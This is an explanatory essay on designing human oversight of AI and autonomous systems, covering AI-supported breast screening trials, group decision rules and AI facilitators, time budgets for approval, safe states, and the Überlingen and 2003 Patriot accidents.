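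Deferral reduces people's workload by leaving some cases entirely to the AI. If the AI is confidently wrong about a dangerous action in one of those cases, nobody has a chance to stop it. Like the workload-based referrals described earlier, deferral therefore suits only actions that the AI could acceptably decide alone. It also depends on future cases resembling the training data. A new type of sensor or a change in staff could make the software's predictions wrong without any visible sign.

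### AI in two-reader breast screening

Breast screening is the best example of these rules in use, because many European programmes already have two people read every mammogram. If the two disagree, further readers usually decide through arbitration or a consensus meeting. Programmes can also follow women for several years to count the cancers that screening missed. Because radiologists are in short supply, several countries have tried giving an AI part of the second reader's job.

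The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so their readings were not independent of it.

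In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. There were 1.55 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next, per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's target of showing that AI support was no more than 20% worse, but it does not establish that AI support reduced interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

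Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the trial's method found 29% more cancers at screening and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method. The trial tested the marks on the images and the AI's allocation of readers together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from each.

Under a rule like MASAI's, the number of readers for each case also depends on the software version. In the comparison of versions, the older one gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10, and the newer one gave 93.5% that score. Under MASAI's rule, the remaining cancers would have had only one reader. An organisation that updates its AI should therefore check which cases have moved to a lower level of review.

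Germany's PRAIM study kept both readers and added AI support for one or both. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI labelled 57% of examinations as normal before radiologists read them. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it showed nothing until a radiologist had judged the examination to be normal. It then displayed an alert that marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

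The study covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. Screening with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The proportion of women called back for more tests was about the same. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers among examinations that the AI had labelled normal, which they would have missed if they had trusted those labels completely.

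PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and some preferred it for examinations already labelled normal. The researchers adjusted for this, but such a strong selection effect makes the result less certain than MASAI's. The published results also leave out interval cancers, so they cannot show whether the additional cancers found at screening would otherwise have caused harm. The alerts are still a useful model for approvals because the reviewer commits to an answer first, and the AI intervenes only if it strongly disagrees.

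Neither programme tested the hybrid confirmation tree, but a British study came closer. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They replaced the second reader's historical decision with that of Google's AI, and 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated cases according to each centre's rules. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, as in the tree.

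One person and the AI together were no worse than two people, within the study's 5% margin, and halved the number of initial readings. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158, or from 3.9% of cases to 9.4%. Arbitrations take longer than ordinary readings and may require a more senior reader, but the researchers still estimated that total reading time there would fall by 36%. The disagreement rate was far below the 20% to 49% in the tree's datasets, probably because most mammograms are plainly normal.

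Arbitration removed most of the AI's potential benefit. The study included 371 cancers that doctors diagnosed only later, between screenings or at the next round. The human reader or the AI flagged 124 of them, but arbitrators recalled only 31 of these women. Two human readers flagged 51, and arbitrators recalled 21 of those women.

The 93 mistakes were probably not all careless. In 36 of the 84 cases where experts had recorded the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place. The arbitrators also had good reason to be sceptical, since overruling flags cut false recalls from about 5,300 to 1,400. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) explains that arbitrators saw the first reader's opinion and the AI's marks, so they were making primed checks rather than the independent judgments the tree requires. It is unknown whether independent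 arbitrators would have caught more of the cancers.

Designers should be careful with simulated results. A companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated replacing the second reader with the same version of Google's AI and estimated that screening would find 17.7% more cancers. When real people arbitrated in Warren and colleagues' study, the detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two studies used different groups of centres, so the comparison is rough, but the tree's performance in use could similarly fall short of its calculated accuracy.

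There is some evidence from live use that one person and an AI can replace two people. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, the AI was an additional reader, and radiologists could not see its results when making their own readings, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Eisemann and colleagues report that in this study one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

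A programme can also let agreement between a person and the AI settle only certain decisions. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 ways of using an AI with 10,889 women in Scotland. In one simulated version, the AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first that a woman did not need to be recalled. If either wanted to recall her, a second person read the mammogram as usual. This would have cut the reading workload by 37% and still found every cancer that routine double reading found.

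The researchers combined this with an extra check, which they ran live. When two human readers had cleared a woman but the AI had not, people looked at her mammogram again. They reviewed 1,345 such cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers. Most of these reviews took less than 30 seconds. In the combined design, the AI can remove the need for a reading or trigger another one, but it can't recall a woman or overrule a person who wants to recall her.

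## Helping a group reach a decision together

People can combine separate judgments without talking. A half-hour meeting of five people takes two and a half hours of staff time, enough for 50 three-minute reviews. Discussion also ends the independence that makes a second judgment valuable. A group should therefore meet only if discussion can achieve something that separate answers can't.

### When discussion is worth its cost

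Discussion is most useful when people hold different pieces of the relevant information. Suppose the system that runs a town's water supply detects bacteria and proposes raising the chlorine dose above its normal range. A chemist knows which dose would kill the bacteria. A network engineer knows that a closed valve would trap heavily chlorinated water in one district. A hospital manager knows that the extra chlorine could overwhelm the filters on the dialysis machines. If they vote without talking first, each may vote differently than they would if they knew what the others know, and no method of counting the votes can combine their knowledge.

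The chemist and the manager may also agree on the facts but value the outcomes differently. The chemist may put the whole town's safety first, while the manager puts 12 dialysis patients first. A vote would settle the matter, but a discussion might produce an option both could accept, such as sending the hospital clean water by tanker. Talking also helps a group find out whether it disagrees about facts or values. Better evidence can resolve a dispute about the dose, but not one about whose safety matters more.

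The third reason is that the hospital's staff are more likely to carry out their part of the plan willingly if they had a say in it. This works only if the discussion can still change the decision.

If the question is simply whether a request names the right valve, none of this applies, and one person can check it alone.

### Unanimity, majority and consensus

A group should choose its decision rule before it starts talking, because the rule determines what happens to someone who objects alone. Under majority rule, an action goes ahead if more than half the members approve it, so the others can outvote a lone objector without answering the objection. Under unanimity, every member must approve, so a lone objector can stop the action. Under consensus, the group talks until nobody still objects, though members may consent to an action that isn't their first choice. A lone objector can stop the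 action in principle, but everyone else is waiting for that person to give way.

The table compares the rules for three people who must approve an action before a system takes it. Each person misses 20% of dangerous actions and wrongly objects to 5% of sound ones, and their errors are independent. For consensus, the table assumes that a lone objector gives way half the time and that two or more objectors always hold firm.

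| Rule | Dangerous actions missed | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Consensus | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 0.7% |

If lone objectors always gave way, consensus would produce the same results as a majority vote, but the record would show that everyone had agreed. Organisations also use "consensus" loosely, sometimes for unanimity and sometimes for a chair's impression that most people are content, so their rules should specify what an objector can do.

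With a human on the loop, where the system acts unless people intervene, unanimity has the opposite effect. If everyone must agree before the group can stop an action, one person who sees no danger can keep it going. A quorum smaller than the whole group is a compromise between the rules and is most useful when some members can't join in time.

### How group discussions go wrong

Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term in 1972, using cases such as the failed US-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, had opposed the plan in private memos and later regretted saying so little in the meetings. Janis chose famous failures and looked for what they had in common, so his cases can't show how often groupthink occurs or how often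 close groups decide well.

A group can also fail without any pressure to agree, because its members spend their time on what they all already know. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the members together have enough information to identify the best option but no member does alone. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Scored at one point per favourable fact and minus one per unfavourable fact, Eldoron had 6 points, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only a subset of the facts, in which Myloria came first with 3 points. Only 31% of the groups that talked for ten minutes without help chose Eldoron.

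*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why unshared facts may not come up in discussion. There may be too many facts to keep track of, quiet members may never mention theirs, and the group may settle on a favourite before hearing all the facts. The city task also shows why a unanimous first vote can mislead. All five members could independently prefer Myloria, and a chair who saw this might reasonably think there was nothing to discuss.

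Deference to rank makes both problems worse. Once a senior person has spoken, junior members may keep a doubt or an inconvenient fact to themselves, as nurses sometimes do when they check a senior colleague's work. American courts-martial guard against this by requiring a secret written ballot on the verdict. The most junior member collects and counts the votes.

### A procedure for discussion

The following procedure addresses each of these failures.

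1. Each member privately records a judgment, a level of confidence and the facts behind it, before seeing anyone else's answer or an AI's recommendation.
2. A facilitator circulates the reasons without names, putting facts that only one person listed at the top.
3. The group discusses those facts and then the options. The most senior member speaks last.
4. Each member votes again in private, and the group applies the rule it chose beforehand. Anyone who still objects adds the reason to the record.

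The first step keeps early speakers from steering everyone else. Circulating the reasons matters even if the first votes all agree, because one person may have listed a fact that would change those votes. The second private vote lets people change their minds, or not, without others watching. In the chlorine case, the dialysis filters would be at the top of the facilitator's list because only the hospital manager knew about them.

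The Delphi method is an older, more formal version of this procedure. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s to collect forecasts from military experts. The experts never meet. A facilitator sends them a question, collects their answers and reasons, and returns an anonymous summary. The experts can then revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers change little or the group has completed an agreed number of rounds.

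Suppose five specialists estimate how long contaminated water will take to reach a hospital. Their first answers are 3, 5, 6, 6 and 14 hours, with a median of 6. The specialist who said 14 explains that a valve is shut for repairs, so the water has to take a longer route. The others didn't know this. In the second round they answer 8, 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the median rises to 11. If the facilitator had shared only the median, the specialist who knew about the valve might have moved towards 6, and the group would have converged on a worse answer.

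People in a Delphi exercise may move towards the middle simply because others are there, so convergence is not evidence of accuracy. The method also gives a lot of power to the facilitator, who writes the questions and summarises the reasons. It suits estimates such as times, doses and probabilities, but not a choice between protecting the town and protecting the dialysis patients, because taking the median of two incompatible priorities does not produce a plan.

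### Whether groups rely on AI more than individuals do

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether groups catch more of an AI's mistakes than individuals do. The study recruited 326 people online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, participants saw eight facts and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used. Ninety-three participants decided alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each case in a text chat and had to agree on an answer. Each individual or group judged six defendants.

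| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, and the small difference in accuracy between them was not statistically significant. At the rates in the table, groups are 13 percentage points more accurate than individuals when the AI is right and 15 points less accurate when it is wrong, so they do better overall if the AI is right more than about 54% of the time. COMPAS was right on 57% of the cases in the pool. But if following a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the AI would have to be right about 85% of the time for groups to do better.

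Groups also had some advantages. They were more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled the AI. Individuals were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while the gap for groups was about 2 points.

In the chat logs, some members let the AI decide when they could not agree, which may partly explain the groups' reliance on it. "Let's just go with the machine," one wrote. This reverses the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person settles a disagreement. People here handed the hardest cases to the AI because the rules required them to agree on something.

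Natali, Marconi and colleagues found the opposite pattern in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. In their study, 46 master's students worked on 19 logic puzzles, alone or in groups of four, with advice from a simulated AI that was right on 13 of them. Everyone first answered privately. Individuals with the AI got 69% of their final answers right, about the same as the AI's 68%, while groups got 75% to 79% right. Group members were also less likely than individuals to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one.

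This is weak evidence because the experiment was small. The paper describes six groups, although its statistics imply seven, and the groups did not do significantly better than the AI. Natali and colleagues conclude that talking to peers helped most. But in the groups that talked before consulting the AI, errors fell from 38 to 32 after discussion and then to 19 after the AI's advice. These groups had another minute to talk after seeing the advice, so the second drop can't be entirely due to the AI, but it is hard to credit peers with most of the improvement.

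The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measured different things. Chiang and colleagues counted every case in which the final answer matched a wrong recommendation, even if the members would have made the same mistake unaided. Natali and colleagues counted only those in which people started with the right answer and then abandoned it.

Expertise is unlikely to explain the remaining difference, since neither study used experts. The AI's accuracy does not explain it well either. The simulated AI was more accurate than COMPAS and was set up to get its first nine answers right so that people would trust it, yet groups resisted its mistakes better.

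The task is a more likely explanation. A member who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can prove in a chat that a defendant will reoffend. The procedure also differed. The students committed to private answers before seeing any advice, while the people judging defendants saw the AI's prediction from the start. Neither study varied the task and the procedure separately, so we can't tell which mattered more. Approving an autonomous system's action is often more like predicting reoffending than solving a puzzle. For such decisions, hiding the AI's recommendation until members have answered is an easy precaution. The rules should also specify what happens if the group can't agree, so that the AI doesn't become the tie-breaker by default.

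### Second opinions and panels of advisers

A reviewer who is unsure about an AI's recommendation might ask for a second opinion instead of calling a meeting. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested the effect of second opinions in three experiments with 428, 516 and 336 people. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some also saw another person's judgment.

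In the first experiment, people who always saw a second opinion followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. The effect was larger when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right three times as often, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out and accuracy did not change significantly. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. This made no significant difference, so people seem to have responded to the disagreement rather than its source. Two of the four versions made people less accurate than having no second opinion.

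The third experiment let people request a second opinion. Across all participants, the results were similar to the earlier ones. Those who asked at least once followed the AI's mistakes less often without rejecting more of its right answers, but only if the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. People who ask for help may differ from those who don't, so the benefit is promising but not established.

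Participants also worked fast. In the first experiment, the median person finished in 176 seconds, though the 20 reviews contained at least 5,600 words. Many must have skimmed the reviews and relied on the advice, and a careful reviewer might use a second opinion differently.

Another option is to consult several AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each right exactly 70% of the time. Each person made 50 predictions about incomes, reoffending or whether two people would want a second date. On income, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with one. On dating, median accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. Three advisers made no significant difference on reoffending, and five were not significantly better than one on any task.

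If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority vote among three would have been right 78.4% of the time, and among five, 83.7%. But they were all trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many mistakes.

How much the advisers agreed with each other mattered more than how many there were. The table shows what people with three advisers did when their first answer differed from the advisers' majority answer.

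| | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept their own right answer against a wrong majority** | | |
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |
| **Switched from a wrong answer to a right majority** | | |
| Income | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% |

A single dissent made people much more willing to stand by their answers, whether right or wrong. It weakened the pressure to conform without making people much better at telling good advice from bad. When five advisers split three to two, their advice brought no significant improvement. The researchers did not assign the dissents at random, and cases on which all the AIs agree may differ from the others, which could explain part of the effect.

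Seeing an adviser dissent might encourage a reviewer to object. For a dangerous action, a designer may want this effect even if it causes some false stops, since a false stop usually does less harm than a wrong approval. The interface should then show each adviser's answer and reasons, because a summary such as "the panel recommends approval" hides any dissent.

### AI as devil's advocate

The AI in the studies above gave an answer, but an AI can also take part in the discussion without recommending anything. For example, it can play devil's advocate and argue against the prevailing view. People often do this badly because they don't believe what they are saying, and they may worry about annoying their colleagues, whereas an AI has no standing in the group to lose.

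Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested four versions of a GPT-3.5 devil's advocate with 120 groups, again on reoffending. In a procedure close to the one recommended above, members predicted privately, saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case and then gave a final answer, and the majority decided. The devil's advocate challenged either the AI's prediction or the group's initial majority, and either raised three points at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

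Of the four versions of the devil's advocate, only the one that kept challenging the AI's prediction made groups significantly more accurate than groups without one. The gain was 0.135 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). The interval barely excludes zero, and with four comparisons against the control group, one such result could easily be due to chance. None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong, the main problem they were meant to solve.

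Members of the most accurate groups, which had a devil's advocate, gave their own performance the lowest rating of any condition. They also rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. An organisation that chose between these tools by asking staff which they liked could have rejected the only one that seemed to help. Staff reactions still matter, because people may ignore or switch off a tool that irritates them, and some participants mocked the devil's advocate when it repeated itself.

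The AI's arguments against the majority also supported any member in the minority, but they had no significant effect on accuracy. A current model might be more persuasive than the early one tested. But more persuasive arguments for the minority would help only if the minority is right, and the AI may not be able to tell whether it is. A more modest design would have the AI prompt the majority to respond to the objector's reasons before the final vote. This would keep a lone objector from being ignored, without putting the AI on either side.

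### AI as facilitator

A facilitator manages the discussion and leaves the judgment to the members. In the city experiment, Alsobay and colleagues compared groups with no facilitator, a single message asking everyone to share what they knew, an untrained human facilitator, or GPT-4o as the facilitator. Neither kind of facilitator had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds, often calling on people who had said little.

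| Facilitation | Every member added a new fact | Chose the best city | Would have chosen it by adding up the facts they mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| One message | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 23% | 63% |

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more facts, out of a possible 30, than groups without help, but they did not choose better. The differences in the last two columns were not statistically significant. Most groups with GPT-4o had brought up enough facts to identify Eldoron (right-hand column), but facts about Myloria, everyone's first choice, seemed to count for more in their decisions. Because sharing facts was not enough, a facilitator might do more good by helping the group list the points for and against each option in one place and then asking each member to score them.

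Córdova and colleagues had better results. In 138 groups of three, members chose one of three candidates for a university job. The right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each member saw six of each candidate's ten ratings, including two that nobody else saw. A facilitator based on GPT-5 read the chat and stepped in only when it judged it would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for another candidate. It had no access to the ratings. In one version it posted to the whole group, and in the other it messaged each member privately.

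All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) without a facilitator, and in 26 of 46 (56.5%) with either version of the facilitator. This is a large improvement, but the measure combines accuracy with agreement, since a group counted as a failure if even one member was wrong. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high in facilitated groups, so part of the gain may come from persuading the last member to join the other two. More unanimity is not necessarily an improvement for an organisation that wants to hear from lone objectors.

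Several differences could explain why this facilitator helped and the earlier one didn't. GPT-5 is a stronger model, and it intervened when needed instead of on a timer. Mistakes were also easier to correct in the hiring task. Its members started out favouring different candidates, so they had a reason to share what they knew, while everyone in the city task began with the same wrong favourite. The hiring groups also knew exactly how to identify the best candidate and earned a bonus for choosing correctly. A facilitator may therefore help most when people already disagree and share a standard for judging the options.

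Satisfaction was again a poor indicator of accuracy. The public and private facilitators led to equally good decisions, but people rated the public one higher on seven of eight questions. Some disliked not knowing what the private one was telling the others. In both experiments, people with and without a facilitator rated their group's discussion similarly. Group members can't easily notice facts that nobody mentioned, so they can be satisfied with a discussion that missed the decisive fact.

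When a group is deciding whether to approve a system's action, a public facilitator is the safer choice because everyone can see and challenge what it says. It should be separate from the system that proposed the action, for the same reason that an AI judge should be. A facilitator that writes the summaries can influence the decision by leaving something out, even if it makes no recommendations.

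### Applying these results to a system that is waiting to act

Almost all the participants in these experiments were strangers or students with no special expertise, who spent from a few seconds to ten minutes on a decision. Most worked online under a nickname or an avatar, so nobody had to contradict a manager. The experiments therefore can't show whether private votes or an AI facilitator would help a junior engineer speak up, though this may be the most valuable use of these methods.

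The researchers also chose tasks with a right answer so they could measure accuracy. The results therefore apply only to pooling information, one of the three reasons for holding a discussion. They don't show whether an AI participant helps people resolve a conflict of values. They also don't show whether the people affected, such as patients or residents, would accept the result, because participants' satisfaction with a ten-minute chat is a poor measure of that.

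Finally, none of these groups had to decide while an autonomous system waited. Unlike a defendant's record, the contamination in a water main keeps moving while people discuss it. Delay causes harm that the experiments did not measure, and it can also make the group's information out of date. If the chemist recorded a judgment at 2 p.m. and the group votes at 2.40, the proposed dose may no longer be right. The software should show everyone the latest readings just before the final vote, mark what has changed since their first answers, and reopen the discussion if a change affects the reasons they gave.

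## Acting when there is no time to consult

A group discussing a contaminated water main can check new readings before it votes, but some dangers cause harm before the group has joined the call. For each kind of action, a designer therefore needs to know whether people can consult while the system waits, and what the system should do if they can't.

### The time budget

A simple subtraction shows whether there is time for live approval:

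time to spare = time until harm − time to notify people − time to understand − time to discuss − time to carry out the decision

If the result is negative, live approval is not a safeguard, even if the procedure describes it as one. The table gives invented time budgets for two faults in a town's water supply.

| | Contamination approaches homes | Pressure surge threatens a main |
|---|---|---|
| Time until harm | 60 minutes | 30 seconds |
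| Notify | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Understand | 10 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Discuss | 20 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Carry out | 10 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Time to spare | 15 minutes | −65 seconds |

Even one person acting without discussion would respond to the pressure surge five seconds late, so people have to decide how to handle surges before one happens.

Designers should count time from when the system detects the fault and budget for slow responses as well as typical ones. If notifying people takes 25 minutes on one night in ten, the contamination budget is five minutes short on those nights.

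Warning people earlier can help more than hurrying them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposed AI for power grids that alerts operators in advance when it has little confidence in its planned actions. In air traffic management, planners can balance flights against controllers' workload up to seven days ahead, which leaves ample time to review a machine's recommendations. However, early forecasts are less certain, so people will spend some time on problems that never occur.

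### How many reviewers answer in time

Suppose three reviewers are asked to approve an action, and each independently has a 0.9 probability of answering before the deadline. All three answer in time 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), at least two 97.2% of the time, and at least one 99.9% of the time. If all three must approve, approval would therefore not arrive in time in more than a quarter of emergencies, even if no reviewer objected.

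| Reviewers who answer in time | Each answers 90% of the time | Each answers 50% of the time | Each answers 90% of the time, with shared outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 72.9% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| At least two | 97.2% | 50.0% | 94.2% |
| At least one | 99.9% | 87.5% | 95.0% |

The 50% column shows the effect of a tighter deadline. In the last column, a network failure makes all three reviewers unreachable in 5% of emergencies. Each still answers 90% of the time overall, but the chance that nobody answers rises from 0.1% to 5%. Adding reviewers on the same network would barely reduce that 5%, but adding one with a separate connection could reduce it a lot. An emergency can also cause the outage, as when a storm that damages the pumps may also bring down the phone lines.

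A larger pool of reviewers makes a quorum easier to reach. If any two of five reviewers can approve an action, enough of them answer in time in 99.95% of cases. But a larger pool also contains more pairs who could conspire, and the organisation has to keep all five trained.

### What the system can do in the meantime

If the system can enter a safe state, people have as long as that state lasts to decide what to do. A pumping station that shuts down while its tank holds six hours of water gives them up to six hours, less the time needed to restart. The shutdown means lost service, and it may create new risks if it lasts too long.

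Stopping is not always safe. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a patient who can't breathe unaided may die within minutes if a ventilator stops. The closest the aircraft has to a safe state is steady flight while it has fuel to spare, followed by a landing. The ventilator should keep the last settings a clinician approved and sound an alarm so that staff can take over. Even those settings may become harmful if the patient's condition changes.

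A state that is usually safe can be dangerous in some circumstances. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally a sensible way to get out of traffic. Designers should therefore specify what the system must check before it enters its safe state, and when it should stay where it is.

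Where no safe state exists, people can agree in advance on limits within which the system may act. For the pressure surge, they might let it open a relief valve for up to two minutes whenever the pressure passes a set level. Hobbs and Li describe run time assurance, a way to enforce such limits. A simple monitor that engineers fully understand checks each command from a more complex controller and changes any command that would break a safety constraint.

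Setting limits in advance lets people be consulted when they have time to think. However, the limits cover only situations that people foresaw, and people may switch off a monitor that intervenes too often. In a study that Hobbs and Li cite, a pilot said that pilots would probably turn off an automatic ground collision system after a single mistake.

Another option is to require two people to start an action but let any one person stop it. Suppose each of three reviewers is available 90% of the time, recognises 80% of dangerous actions and wrongly objects to 5% of sound ones, all independently.

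| Rule for stopping | Dangerous actions stopped | Sound actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can stop | 97.8% | 12.9% |
| Two reviewers must agree to stop | 80.9% | 0.6% |

The one-person rule is much safer if stopping does little harm, but it lets one mistaken or malicious person halt everything. An organisation could limit this by making one person's stop expire after ten minutes unless a second person extends it. Neither version suits a system that is dangerous to stop. For an aircraft, the single reviewer might instead be able to cancel a new manoeuvre and return the aircraft to its previous flight path, if that path is still clear.

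With a veto window, the system announces an action, waits for a set time and proceeds unless someone objects. The window delays every action, including the sound ones, and helps only if people see the announcement. If each of the three reviewers independently has a 50% chance of seeing it within a minute, and still recognises 80% of dangerous actions, together they stop 78.4% of dangerous actions. Silence could mean that people agree or that they are asleep. The system could require at least one person to confirm that they are watching, and enter a safe state if nobody does.

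Reviewing an action afterwards doesn't delay it, but it can't prevent the first harm. The review can prevent a repeat only if it finishes before the system does the same thing again. For example, a system that acts 1,000 times an hour will act 168,000 times between weekly reviews.

### Opposite instructions at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision warning system. The two units coordinate, so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend. The timeline in the table comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German air accident investigation bureau.

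| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend, as the Tupolev's pilot starts to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says that TCAS is telling them to climb, and the instructor in command replies that the controller is guiding them down |
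| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster, and the copilot points this out |

The collision came 36 seconds after the conflicting instructions. The controller's first instruction alone took almost eight seconds to say. The people involved would have had to notice the conflict, agree on an answer and change the aircraft's path in the remaining time.

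With five people in its cockpit, the Tupolev had enough reviewers. The copilot, who had no official role on the flight, twice pointed out the instruction that would have helped avoid the collision. But the crew had no clear rule for choosing between TCAS and the controller. The BFU found that the international and national regulations, the manufacturer's instructions and the airlines' procedures were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to *Überlingen*, an article by MiGFlug, a company that sells flights, one manual forbade manoeuvres against TCAS, while the TCAS guide for pilots described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control.

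The captain of the Boeing had a clearer task because he had only one instruction to follow. He was alone at the controls, as the copilot had left for the lavatory 12 seconds before the first warning. He began to descend within about two seconds of the TCAS instruction. He acted faster than the five-person crew could resolve its two instructions, though one crash can't show that one person reacts better than five.

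The investigators recommended that TCAS take precedence, and international rules now require pilots to follow its instructions even if a controller contradicts them. TCAS was coordinating both aircraft, while the controller had noticed the danger too late, did not know what instructions TCAS had given the crews, and said the other aircraft was to the Tupolev's right when it was on the left. These reasons are specific to this task and do not mean that machines should generally overrule people. The designer of any system that can give urgent instructions should decide beforehand which source takes precedence and make sure that everyone follows the same rule.

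Two controllers were on the night shift in Zurich, but one was resting. The BFU found that managers had tolerated this practice for years. The roster therefore overstated how many people could respond in time, and any quorum calculation based on rosters would do the same.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

At Überlingen, a crew followed a person's instruction over a machine's correct one. The opposite happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Army crews trusted incorrect output from their Patriot air defence system. They shot down a British Tornado jet on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three people.

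Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery was following its rules for self-defence. One contributory factor was the failure of the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers radio queries to show that an aircraft is friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the equipment had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally.

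The RAF's board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. The crew had some time to check, but the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting would have been dangerous if the target had been a real missile, since it would have hit the battery.

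The crews' trust was also unjustified for reasons they may not have known. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that earlier tests had shown that the system could misclassify targets. The operators' training, which emphasised routine drills, did not cover this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because they largely did what the Army had trained them to do.

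American Patriot units fired on 11 targets, two of which were friendly aircraft. This 18% error rate partly reflects how rare enemy missiles were. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, so the units mistakenly fired on only about one friendly flight in 20,500. A system's accuracy per object observed can therefore sound reassuring even when its accuracy per action is poor.

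The same automation also protected people from missiles. The Board judged that Patriot had stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none caused damage or deaths. It acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system, but found such a system poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, along with better identification equipment and links between air defence systems.

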